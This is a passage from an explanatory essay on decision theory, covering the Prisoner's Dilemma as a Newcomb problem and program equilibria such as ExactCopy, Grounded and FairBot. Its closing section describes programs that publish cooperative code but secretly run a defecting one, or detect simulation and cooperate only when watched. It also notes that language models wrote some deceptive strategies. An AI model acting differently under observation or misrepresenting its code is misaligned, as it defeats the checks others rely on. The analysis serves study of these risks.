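If the match probability differs between the two choices, EDT's advice under Lewis's payoffs depends only on the average of the two probabilities. This isn't true with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose the other prisoner would match your cooperation with probability 0.9 and your defection with probability 0.55. Cooperating is then worth 2.7 and defecting 2.8, so EDT recommends defecting. If you swap the two probabilities, cooperating is worth 1.65 and defecting 1.4, so EDT recommends cooperating, although the average is 0.725 in both cases.

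These must be probabilities given each choice. As Badici explains, the philosopher J. Howard Sobel used this point to argue that some Prisoner's Dilemmas are not Newcomb problems. Suppose you are 99 percent sure that you will defect and, on separate grounds, 99 percent sure that the other prisoner will. You should then be about 98 percent sure that your choices will match. But if you cooperated, there would still be only a 1 percent chance that she did too, so your choice is no evidence about hers. The lazy predictor who says "two boxes" to everyone has a high success rate for much the same reason.

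Badici accepts the example but denies that it refutes Lewis, who took replicas to be people who reason alike, not merely people who will probably do the same thing. This is a fair reading of Lewis, who also allowed for prisoners too unlike each other to reach the threshold. He thought their situation could still count as a version of Newcomb's problem, but one in which every theory recommends defecting.

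José Luis Bermúdez made a more radical objection in 2013, which Badici sets out in two parts. First, a Prisoner's Dilemma can be a Newcomb problem only if the players know that they are similar enough to simulate each other. Second, players who know this are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma, since they can dismiss the outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects. Badici replies that Lewis never required such confidence. With Lewis's payoffs and a match probability of 0.51, the prisoners choose differently 49 percent of the time and EDT still recommends cooperating, so all four outcomes remain possible. *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013) also defends Lewis against Bermúdez.

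The objection also fails for near-perfect replicas. A near-perfect Omega makes it just as unlikely that a player will leave with nothing or with $1,001,000, yet nobody concludes that she isn't facing Newcomb's problem.

### Playing against a replica

Leslie, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), imagines playing a prisoner's dilemma against a computer that simulates him and his surroundings so well that its screen looks like a mirror. He and the replica each have two buttons, CONFESS and DON'T. If both push DON'T, he gets a million minutes of freedom, and if both push CONFESS, he gets a thousand. If he alone confesses, he gets both sums, and if only the replica confesses, he gets nothing. He tests the replica by biting his tongue, waving his arms and suddenly moving his hand toward a button. It copies everything he does, so he pushes DON'T.

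By the dominance argument, Leslie should push CONFESS, since that earns him an extra thousand minutes whatever the replica does. He answers by imagining, in place of the computer, an actor who watches him and tries to do the same. If pushing a button usually causes the actor to push the matching one, it would be foolish to confess on the grounds that this is better whatever the actor does. Leslie doesn't cause the replica to do anything, but he thinks he can guarantee what it will do just as effectively. He calls this quasi-causation. It works in both directions between the replicas, and can run backwards in time if the computer runs its model of him before he chooses.

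A causal decision theorist will agree about the actor but deny that the replica is relevantly similar. She can accept that if Leslie pushes DON'T, the replica almost certainly does too, and still hold that his choice makes no difference to the replica's. Leslie's example doesn't refute her, but it makes her position uncomfortable, because she has to advise him to push CONFESS while he watches the image in front of him reach for the same button.

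Leslie would still push DON'T if the replica failed to match him 49 percent of the time. This agrees with EDT, under which the expected gain from not confessing is 0.02 × 1,000,000 − 1,000, or 19,000 minutes. He also thinks it doesn't matter whether a computer is wrong 8 percent of the time because of an irregular electricity supply or because its model of him is crude.

Under FDT, the source of the correlation between the prisoners' choices can matter a great deal. A prisoner following FDT has reason to cooperate only if the other's choice depends on what her own algorithm returns. The dependence strength s measures how much more likely the other is to cooperate if her algorithm returns "cooperate" instead of "defect". With Lewis's payoffs, cooperating gains sM − K, as one-boxing does. If the computer runs Leslie's algorithm and the electricity supply reverses the result 8 percent of the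 time, s is 0.84. But a crude model might match him 92 percent of the time by copying his past habits. Then s could be 0, and under FDT he should confess.

Against an exact replica with the same information, s is 1. The two must reach the same decision, so an FDT agent compares C with D and cooperates. But if the replicas can toss separate coins and T + L is more than twice C, they do better by sometimes defecting. With payoffs of 10, 3, 1 and 0, two replicas who always cooperate get 3 each, but if each cooperates with probability 2/3, they average about 3.67 each, because one of them often gets the 10.

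CDT recommends one-boxing if the player might be Omega's conscious simulation, but that argument doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma. Omega pays only the original, and the copy wants the original to be rich, whereas each prisoner collects her own winnings. Even if a prisoner can't tell which of two identical people she is, she knows that taking the thousand makes her a thousand dollars richer and costs the other prisoner a million. If she cares only about herself, CDT recommends defecting. She would leave the thousand if she cared about the other's money more than a thousandth as much as her own, but the standard dilemma assumes that she is selfish.

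### A predictor with aims of its own

Omega has examined the player, exists to predict her, and gains nothing from the result, whereas the other prisoner has probably never examined anyone and wants money for herself.

Bermúdez based a later objection on this difference. In Newcomb's problem the agent makes a parametric choice, meaning that she can treat her circumstances as given. In the dilemma she makes a strategic choice, since the result depends on another person who is also trying to choose well. According to Neal, Bermúdez argued that players in a strategic choice by definition know nothing about each other's choices, so one player's choice can't be evidence about the other's. Neal calls this a dispute about terminology. Two similar people can still face the situation and have to decide what to do, whatever we call it. Badici responds to Bermúdez by arguing that Newcomb's problem is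 enough like a game that two such problems together make a strategic one.

Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, also objects that both prisoners are egoists who rank the outcomes and can gain from cooperating, whereas it isn't clear what would benefit a predictor. At most, he says, the predictor seems to prefer that the player gets something but not everything. He is right about the difference, but Lewis was comparing the decision each prisoner faces with the player's. The other prisoner's aims aren't part of her payoffs and matter to her only as evidence of what the other will do.

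If you know that the other prisoner follows CDT, you know that she will defect whatever you do, just as Cassandra's philosophy student could work out that her box was empty. Defecting is then the right choice under every decision theory. So the dilemma resembles Newcomb's problem only when you are unsure how the other prisoner will reason and you treat your own reasoning as evidence of hers.

A prisoner who knows her own mind well might learn nothing new from her choice. This is the tickle defence again, with a shared inclination to take the money in place of the craving to smoke. Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, replies that the two prisoners might instead share a way of deliberating, and that she can find out what it leads her to choose only by finishing her deliberation. This is a good reply, but Neal points out that it is in tension with Ahmed's view that a lesion couldn't work by affecting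 people's decision rules.

Woodward's other objection concerns Lewis's claim about real life. Countries setting tariffs, companies setting prices and legislators trading votes face the same dilemma many times, often with the same partner. Someone who played Newcomb's game indefinitely would do better to leave the thousand every time, even if the predictor were only a little better than chance. Woodward concludes that we shouldn't apply the dominance argument to ordinary dilemmas. In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, Schmidt-Petri (2005) similarly recommends taking one box if the game repeats indefinitely and both if it happens only once.

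This is good advice about tariffs, but it doesn't affect Lewis's argument about the one-shot dilemma. When the same players meet again, today's choice can affect what the other does tomorrow, so the condition that nothing you do affects your million no longer holds. A causal decision theorist can then cooperate for causal reasons. The objection still weakens Lewis's answer to people who distrust strange examples, because many of the familiar cases he had in mind are repeated games.

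### Two designers with hidden code

In the 2009 LessWrong discussion of timeless decision theory, Wei Dai described a case that distinguishes Omega from the other prisoner. Omega asks two people to each design an artificial agent. The agents face some problems alone, including Newcomb's problem, and then play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against each other with their source code hidden. Each designer's reward is her agent's total score.

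Dai thought it reasonable for two human strangers to defect in such a game. If so, each designer should want her program to take one box from Omega and then defect against the other program. But if both programs run TDT and know it, each will treat the other as an instance of its own algorithm and cooperate. A designer who wanted hers to defect would have to add an exception to the theory.

Dai also considered a CDT program that can rewrite itself. If it expects Omega to inspect its code later, rewriting itself to take one box will cause Omega to fill the box. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the other program can't see its code, rewriting itself to cooperate doesn't change what the other program does, and may lower its own score. So it has a causal reason to become a one-boxer but not a cooperator. He acknowledged that a world full of such programs would do worse than a world full of TDT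 programs.

Defenders of TDT replied that Dai had contradicted himself by calling the designers' decisions independent while using a single argument to work out what both would do. If it is smart for one to defect, and the other defects because she sees this too, their decisions depend on the same reasoning. Anyone who predicts the other player this way is already guessing at her code.

This is a good reply to a designer who predicts her opponent by asking what a rational person would do, because a different answer would have changed her prediction. But she might predict defection because most people defect in such games, as a category predictor would. Her forecast then doesn't come from her own reasoning about what is rational, and it gives her no grounds for thinking that her opponent's choice depends on hers. TDT's defenders accepted that programs whose decisions are largely unrelated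 should defect. The disagreement was therefore mostly about how similarly two skilled designers think, which neither side had measured.

### An opponent from a mixed population

A program that can't see its opponent's code may still have information about what sorts of program it could meet. In one example from the same discussion, it is equally likely to face a TDT program or a CDT program. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a TDT program calculates that if it cooperates, other TDT programs will too and CDT programs will defect, for an average of 1.5. If it defects, both types will defect and it will get 1, so it cooperates.

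The CDT programs do better, averaging 3, because they get 5 from each TDT program and 1 from each other. A designer who could secretly enter one more program, and whose choice was independent of everyone else's, would enter one that defects. But if all the designers reason like this and replace their TDT programs with ones that defect, everyone gets 1.

More generally, suppose that a share s of the population runs your algorithm on the same information, and everyone else chooses independently of it. If the others always defect, cooperating is worth 3s and defecting is worth 1, so an FDT agent should cooperate when s is above 1/3. If the others always cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 − 4s, so s must be above 1/2. With Lewis's payoffs, s only has to be above 0.001 in either case.

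Knowing the share of TDT programs is a reason to cooperate only if the other TDT programs know it too, because a TDT program that wrongly believes it is surrounded by CDT programs will defect. Dai added that the required share rises if defectors can do lasting damage. If they can use their winnings to multiply or take over resources, the share may have to be close to 1, because a single defector could end up with everything.

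In another of Dai's examples, a brain lesion makes one designer defect while everyone else cooperates, and he takes their money. Dai thought this showed that the case for cooperation leads to an absurd result. Another participant answered that the man was lucky, and that nobody could profit by deliberately giving himself such a lesion. Deciding to do so would already be deciding to defect, and people who reason alike would make the same decision. This is right if the others do reason alike, but a cooperator who meets the man with the lesion still loses money.

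### One prediction about a population

Neal thinks that Lewis compared the dilemma with the wrong version of Newcomb's problem. In his example, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each arranged for their employer to pay the other a million dollars. Just before they flee to separate countries, each discovers that she can secretly replace that payment with a thousand dollars to herself. Sue may be a fair replica of Alice, but she is an equally good replica of any similar embezzler, such as Mary, so her choice is not a prediction of Alice in particular.

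For this reason Neal compares the dilemma to his impersonal Newcomb problem, a game with one prediction for everyone. A player's choice in that game is evidence about what the majority chooses. Alice's choice is likewise evidence about what share of embezzlers cooperate, and so about whether Sue does.

How much evidence Alice's choice gives about the other prisoner's choice depends on what she already knows. Neal calculates that with Lewis's payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating unless her prior knowledge is worth at least about 1,000 observed cases, split evenly between cooperating and defecting. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same method gives a match probability of only 2/3, even if Alice knows nothing and considers every possible share of cooperators equally likely. EDT recommends cooperating only above 0.714, so it recommends defecting here. EDT and CDT may therefore agree in an ordinary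 dilemma between strangers.

If embezzlers from one population pair up at random, cooperators get $1,000 less on average than defectors. For cooperators to come out ahead, Neal says, there must be several groups with different shares of cooperators, and people must meet partners from their own group. Suppose that there are two groups of equal size, one with 80 percent cooperators and the other with 20 percent:

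| | Average for cooperators | Average for defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Group with 80 percent cooperators | $800,000 | $801,000 |
| Group with 20 percent cooperators | $200,000 | $201,000 |
| Both groups together | $680,000 | $321,000 |

This is Simpson's paradox again, and Alice can't change groups by cooperating. Neal thinks she should defect. He attributes any discomfort with this advice to a moral intuition that conflicts with the story's assumption of complete selfishness.

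His comparison suits strangers, but it doesn't fit Leslie's replica, whose choice predicts Leslie's far better than it predicts anyone else's. The argument from averages also assumes that the share of cooperators stays the same while one person's choice varies. If everyone in a group ran Alice's algorithm on the same information, they would all cooperate or all defect, so if Alice cooperated, there would be no defectors in her group doing better than her. Under FDT she should then cooperate, even though Sue's choice would predict Mary's just as well.

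Neal extends the comparison to voting. Suppose a referendum passes only if more than half of those eligible vote for it, and a selfish supporter is deciding whether to vote. Her vote will almost certainly not change the result, but her decision to vote is evidence that people like her are voting too. EDT can therefore recommend voting where CDT recommends staying at home.

He then reverses the correlation. A voter who supports the liberal candidate is both tolerant, which inclines people to be liberal, and conscientious, which inclines them to be conservative. She thinks that conscientious people decide whether to vote much as she does, and that most of them support the other side. Her voting would therefore be evidence that more of her opponents will vote, so under EDT she should stay at home, even if voting takes almost no effort. An FDT agent would stay at home for this reason only if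 her opponents' decisions depended on the output of her algorithm, and a shared personality trait isn't enough to show that they do.

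## Programs that predict each other

Two players who are computer programs don't have to guess how alike they are, because each can read the other's code. In what game theorists call a program game, two people each submit a program, which receives the text of both programs and returns "cooperate" or "defect". The two people then collect the payoffs, which are again 5 for defecting alone, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Each program is therefore both a player in the dilemma and a predictor of the other player. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither person could do better by submitting a different program while the other person's stayed the same.

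An author who follows CDT has reason to want a program that cooperates under the right conditions, because the other program will read her program's code, so what she writes has an ordinary causal effect on what it does. Wei Dai's two designers had no such influence, because neither program could see the other's code.

### Simulating the opponent and copying its move

The obvious way to reward cooperation is to run the opponent and do whatever it does:

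```
def Copycat(opponent):
    return opponent(Copycat)     # what the opponent returns when it reads Copycat
```

Copycat works well if its author publishes it before the other author writes a program. A program that defects against Copycat will get 1 and one that cooperates will get 3, so the second author writes one that cooperates.

But two Copycats never finish. The first program runs its opponent, which runs the first program again, and so on. No run can return an answer until the one inside it does. In agent simulates predictor, the agent could run the predictor to the end because the predictor didn't run her. Here each program runs the other, so extra computing power only makes the chain longer.

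Even someone who could see the whole chain at once couldn't tell what the programs would do, because the rule that each program does what the other does is satisfied whether both cooperate or both defect. A successful program needs something that stops the chain and favours cooperation.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program avoids the chain by not running the opponent at all:

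```
def ExactCopy(opponent):
    if text(opponent) == text(ExactCopy):  return "cooperate"
    else:                                  return "defect"
```

R. Preston McAfee described a program like ExactCopy in 1984, and J. V. Howard described one in 1988. If both players submit ExactCopy, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's ExactCopy defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player has a reason to switch, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a game they play only once.

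Tennenholtz extended the method to every game with finitely many players and moves. Each player has a floor, the payoff she can secure even when the others try to minimize it. If the players could reach a set of payoffs by choosing their moves independently, and those payoffs give everyone at least her floor, then some program equilibrium produces them. The programs play the strategies that yield those payoffs if all their texts match, and punish any player whose text differs.

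In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee a payoff of only 1 by defecting, which leaves room for lopsided bargains. One program could always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60 percent of the time. The first program would average 1.8 and the second 3.8, and neither author could gain by submitting a different program. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Programs that read each other's code can therefore sustain cooperation, but it is not the only stable result.

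ExactCopy is also fragile. If one author adds a space or a comment, or writes the same procedure in another programming language, the two programs defect against each other. Alice's and Bob's programs, which differed only in a comment, would both defect. To cooperate, the authors have to agree on the exact text in advance.

Looser checks on the text can be exploited. In *49*, a podcast interview with the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld, Filan (2026) recalls a tournament in which many entrants cooperated with any program that contained a particular promise to cooperate. Oesterheld thought the winner of an earlier tournament had contained the words other programs checked for and had defected anyway.

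### Cooperating outright with a small probability

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, went back to simulation and added one line to Copycat:

```
def Grounded(opponent):
    with probability e:  return "cooperate"
    otherwise:           return opponent(Grounded)
```

When Grounded plays itself, each call has a chance e of ending the chain. Let N be the average number of calls, counting the first. The first call always happens, and with probability 1 − e it starts another, which on average has N calls of its own to come. So

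N = 1 + (1 − e)N, which gives N = 1/e

With e = 0.01, a run takes 100 calls on average. The last call returns "cooperate", the call before it copies that answer, and so on back to the first call. Both programs therefore cooperate every time, however small e is. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the opponent's last move. In Grounded, the rounds are simulations and only the outermost one counts.

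A program that always defects against Grounded gets 5 with probability e and 1 otherwise:

5e + (1 − e) = 1 + 4e

This is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating as long as e is below 1/2. Occasional defection is a harder test. If the opponent defects with probability d whenever it runs, Grounded defects only when it simulates the opponent and sees a defection, which has probability (1 − e)d. The opponent's average payoff works out to

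3 + (3e − 1)d − (1 − e)d²

For e up to 1/3, this is never more than 3. But at e = 0.4, a program that defects one time in six averages about 3.017, although one that always defects averages only 2.6. So with these payoffs, two copies of Grounded are in equilibrium only if e is at most 1/3. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, defection, whether constant or occasional, beats cooperation only if e is above 2/3, which is the limit in Oesterheld (2022), *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*.

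A smaller e limits what a defector can gain but requires more calls. At 0.3, Grounded needs only 3.3 calls on average against itself, but a constant defector gets 2.2 against it, while Grounded's author gets 0.7. At 0.01, the defector gets only 1.04, but the average number of calls rises to 100. Filan thought the repeated calls were wasteful. Oesterheld agreed, and suggested that software could recognise the pattern and work out the result without making them.

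### Cooperating if the opponent's cooperation has a proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the simulation with a search for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA):

```
def FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(FairBot) = cooperate":  return "cooperate"
    else:                                          return "defect"
```

If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although one would expect both searches to fail because each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try to predict this outcome got it wrong at first, himself included.

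The reason is Löb's theorem, which also misled Demski and Garrabrant's agent into taking $5 instead of $10. For any statement P:

If PA proves "if PA proves P, then P is true", then PA proves P.

The inner sentence, "if PA proves P, then P", only expresses trust in PA, but if PA proved it for every P, then by Löb's theorem PA would prove every statement, including the false ones. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which P is a contradiction: if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves a contradiction.

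To apply the theorem, let FairBot 1 and FairBot 2 be the two programs, whose code may differ. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

1. It follows from FairBot 1's code that if PA proves B, then A is true. It follows from FairBot 2's code that if PA proves A, then B is true.
2. Suppose PA proves "A and B". It then proves A, and it proves B.
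3. By step 1, both A and B are true. All of this reasoning is simple enough to carry out within PA, so PA proves "if PA proves 'A and B', then A and B are true".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
5. Each program finds the proof it was looking for, and both cooperate.

Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft. The argument doesn't depend on cooperation being good for anyone. FairBot does well because its programmers had it look for a proof that its opponent cooperates. If each program instead looked for a proof that its opponent defects, defected if it found one and otherwise cooperated, the same five steps would show that both defect.

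In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Dennis and Russell studied a relative of FairBot that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against an identical program, this is easy to prove without Löb's theorem, since both halves of the statement are equivalent.

FairBot as written above is not quite a program, because no procedure can decide for every statement whether PA proves it. Critch's version stops after checking all proofs shorter than k characters. If k is too small, two such programs find no proof and defect. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and used it to show that the programs cooperate once k is large enough. He published the theorem in a journal in 2019. The two programs can have different limits if both are high enough. Proofs about longer programs take more characters, so his general result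 lets the limit grow with the length of the opponent's code.

### Identity, a sample or a proof

The three programs form different beliefs about their opponents:

| | What it learns | Cooperates with a reworded copy of itself | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExactCopy | Whether the opponent's text is the same as its own | No | The authors must agree on every character |
| Grounded | What the opponent returned in one run | Yes | Long chains of calls, and a small loss to defectors |
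| FairBot with a length limit | Whether a short enough proof of cooperation exists | Yes, if k is large enough | Many real programs are too complicated to prove things about |

ExactCopy relies on its opponent doing the same thing it does, as in the two-call program, but it can't detect any looser match. Grounded resembles an Omega that runs the agent, and it doesn't need to analyse the code. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, see this as the advantage of simulation when the opponent is something like a large neural network, since proving anything about its output may be impossible. FairBot resembles the programmer who predicts a program's output from its last line.

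Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that Grounded and FairBot cooperate with each other. A proof that Grounded cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, and Grounded would then cooperate too, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. ExactCopy defects against both. Two programmers who have never spoken can therefore write programs that cooperate through quite different methods, provided that neither program requires the other to be an exact copy.

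Barasz and colleagues describe the prisoner's dilemma with shared code as analogous to Newcomb's problem. Critch adds that a program benefits from its cooperative answer before giving it, because the other program has already read its code. Under FDT, a program playing against Grounded should cooperate, because Grounded always cooperates if the program's algorithm returns "cooperate", but only with probability e if it returns "defect". The dependence strength s is therefore 1 − e.

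Both Grounded and FairBot also cooperate with a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would bring 5 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and also that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but takes the 5 from the unconditional cooperator. (It needs PA's consistency as an extra axiom for the second proof.)

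Oesterheld is less sure that this is an improvement. In Filan's interview he imagines an author who chooses at random between two programs. One cooperates with everyone, and the other cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first. A program that seems to be facing the unconditional cooperator might then be in a simulation that the second program is running to see whether it cooperates. Defecting would be a mistake if a simulation were likely enough.

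### Three players and shared randomness

Simulation becomes much harder with a third player. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − e, each run starts 2 − 2e new runs on average. When e is below 1/2, this average is more than one, so the number of runs can grow without limit.

Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, doesn't always help. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection. Player 2 may be a cheat, or may be punishing player 3 for defecting in a deeper simulation, so player 1 can't tell which of them to punish.

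Cooper and colleagues keep programs that simulate each other from running forever by giving them all the same list of random numbers. Each program's depth is how many numbers come before the first one below a threshold e. At depth zero, the program acts at once. At any other depth, it simulates every program at each smaller depth, using a shortened list, and then responds to the whole series of moves. The depth falls with every level of simulation, so the process ends. Many of the simulations are duplicates, so the programs need to store and reuse the results. Otherwise the average running time would be infinite for e below 1/2, even though every run eventually stops.

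If they share random numbers, these programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give every player more than her floor. This nearly matches Tennenholtz's result for exact copies, but doesn't require the programs to have identical text.

Without shared random numbers, some of these equilibria disappear. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates with 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. One lawyer can't stop him, but if the other two both hire lawyers, everyone gets 9.

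Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, depending on one of its random numbers. The other two programs simulate it using their own random numbers, so each simulation independently shows it defecting with probability 3/4. The probability that both hire lawyers is only 9/16, and the first pirate averages 10.75. If they punish him by defecting themselves, he still averages about 10.66. Either way he does better than by cooperating.

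The pirates' simulations are perfectly accurate about how often the first pirate defects, but they don't show what he did this time. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, simulation-based programs can't reproduce all of Tennenholtz's equilibria. They leave open exactly which ones such programs can reproduce.

### Errors and costs

Simulation can also go wrong between two players. The following is a short calculation, not a result from the literature. Suppose that each answer from a simulation has a probability r of arriving reversed. Two copies of Grounded then each cooperate with probability

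(e + (1 − e)r) / (e + 2(1 − e)r)

If one answer in a hundred is wrong, this figure is 98 percent at e = 0.3, 92 percent at e = 0.1 and only 67 percent at e = 0.01. A small e protects Grounded against defectors, but it also lengthens the chain, and each link is another chance for an error that every later call will copy.

The equilibrium fails if running simulations reduces a program's payoff even slightly. A program that always cooperates also gets 3 against Grounded, without that reduction, so each author would rather submit it. But once one author does, the other can submit a program that always defects and get 5.

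*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) covers a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player picks one of eight programs, or randomises among them, and can read the other's code in full. The game has 21 basic equilibria, which can be mixed to produce the others. Mutual cooperation is certain in 16 of them, has probability 11/18 in one, and never occurs in the other four. FairBot with a length limit is the only program that both players use in every fully cooperative equilibrium. The equilibria need not be equally probable, so these counts don't show how likely cooperation is, and a different set of programs would give a different list of equilibria.

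In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the programs, sometimes over repeated games in which the models could adapt their programs. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, some maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive.

### When the code read is not the code run

All of these equilibria depend on each program reading the code that will actually decide the other's move. Critch, Dennis and Russell explicitly assume that institutions have full visibility into each other's "true operating procedures".

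Suppose an author publishes FairBot but secretly runs a program that defects. The honest FairBot finds a valid proof that the published program cooperates, so it cooperates too. It gets 0 and the cheat gets 5. ExactCopy and Grounded would fail in the same way, because ExactCopy would compare the wrong text and Grounded would run the wrong program. The opponent's prediction depends on what the published program returns, so s is 0 for the hidden program, and defecting is its right choice under both FDT and CDT.

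Even with some cheats, honest cooperation beats open defection if more than a third of the published programs are genuine FairBots. The threshold is the same in a mixed population whose other members always defect. But cheating beats both as long as any FairBots remain, because a cheat gets 5 from each of them. Unless someone checks what is running, programmers have a reason to cheat until no honest programs are left.

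In Tennenholtz's version, one computer reads both files and runs them, so neither author can swap the program. But he adds that this computer need not carry out the chosen moves. An author who can ignore her program's answer can make a different move, just as she could by swapping the code. Cooper and colleagues suggest smart contracts, which are programs on a shared ledger that carry out their own terms, as one application of program games. Smart contracts would prevent this problem for moves the ledger controls, such as payments.

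Oesterheld compares a country's laws and public commitments, such as a refusal to negotiate with terrorists, to source code that other countries can read. But officials may break a published rule when following it would have bad consequences, so other governments have to predict what the officials will do as well as read the rule.

A simulator can also mispredict a program whose genuine code it has, if the program can detect that it is being simulated. The program might read a clock or check for an internet connection, cooperate if it seems to be in a simulation, and defect otherwise. Grounded's simulation of it would cooperate, so Grounded would cooperate too and get 0. Cooper and colleagues design their programs so that a simulated program can't detect how many levels of simulation lie above it, but this doesn't help if the program can read a clock. FairBot is better protected if the statement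 it tries to prove covers every possible clock reading. It would then find no proof that such a program always cooperates, so it would defect.
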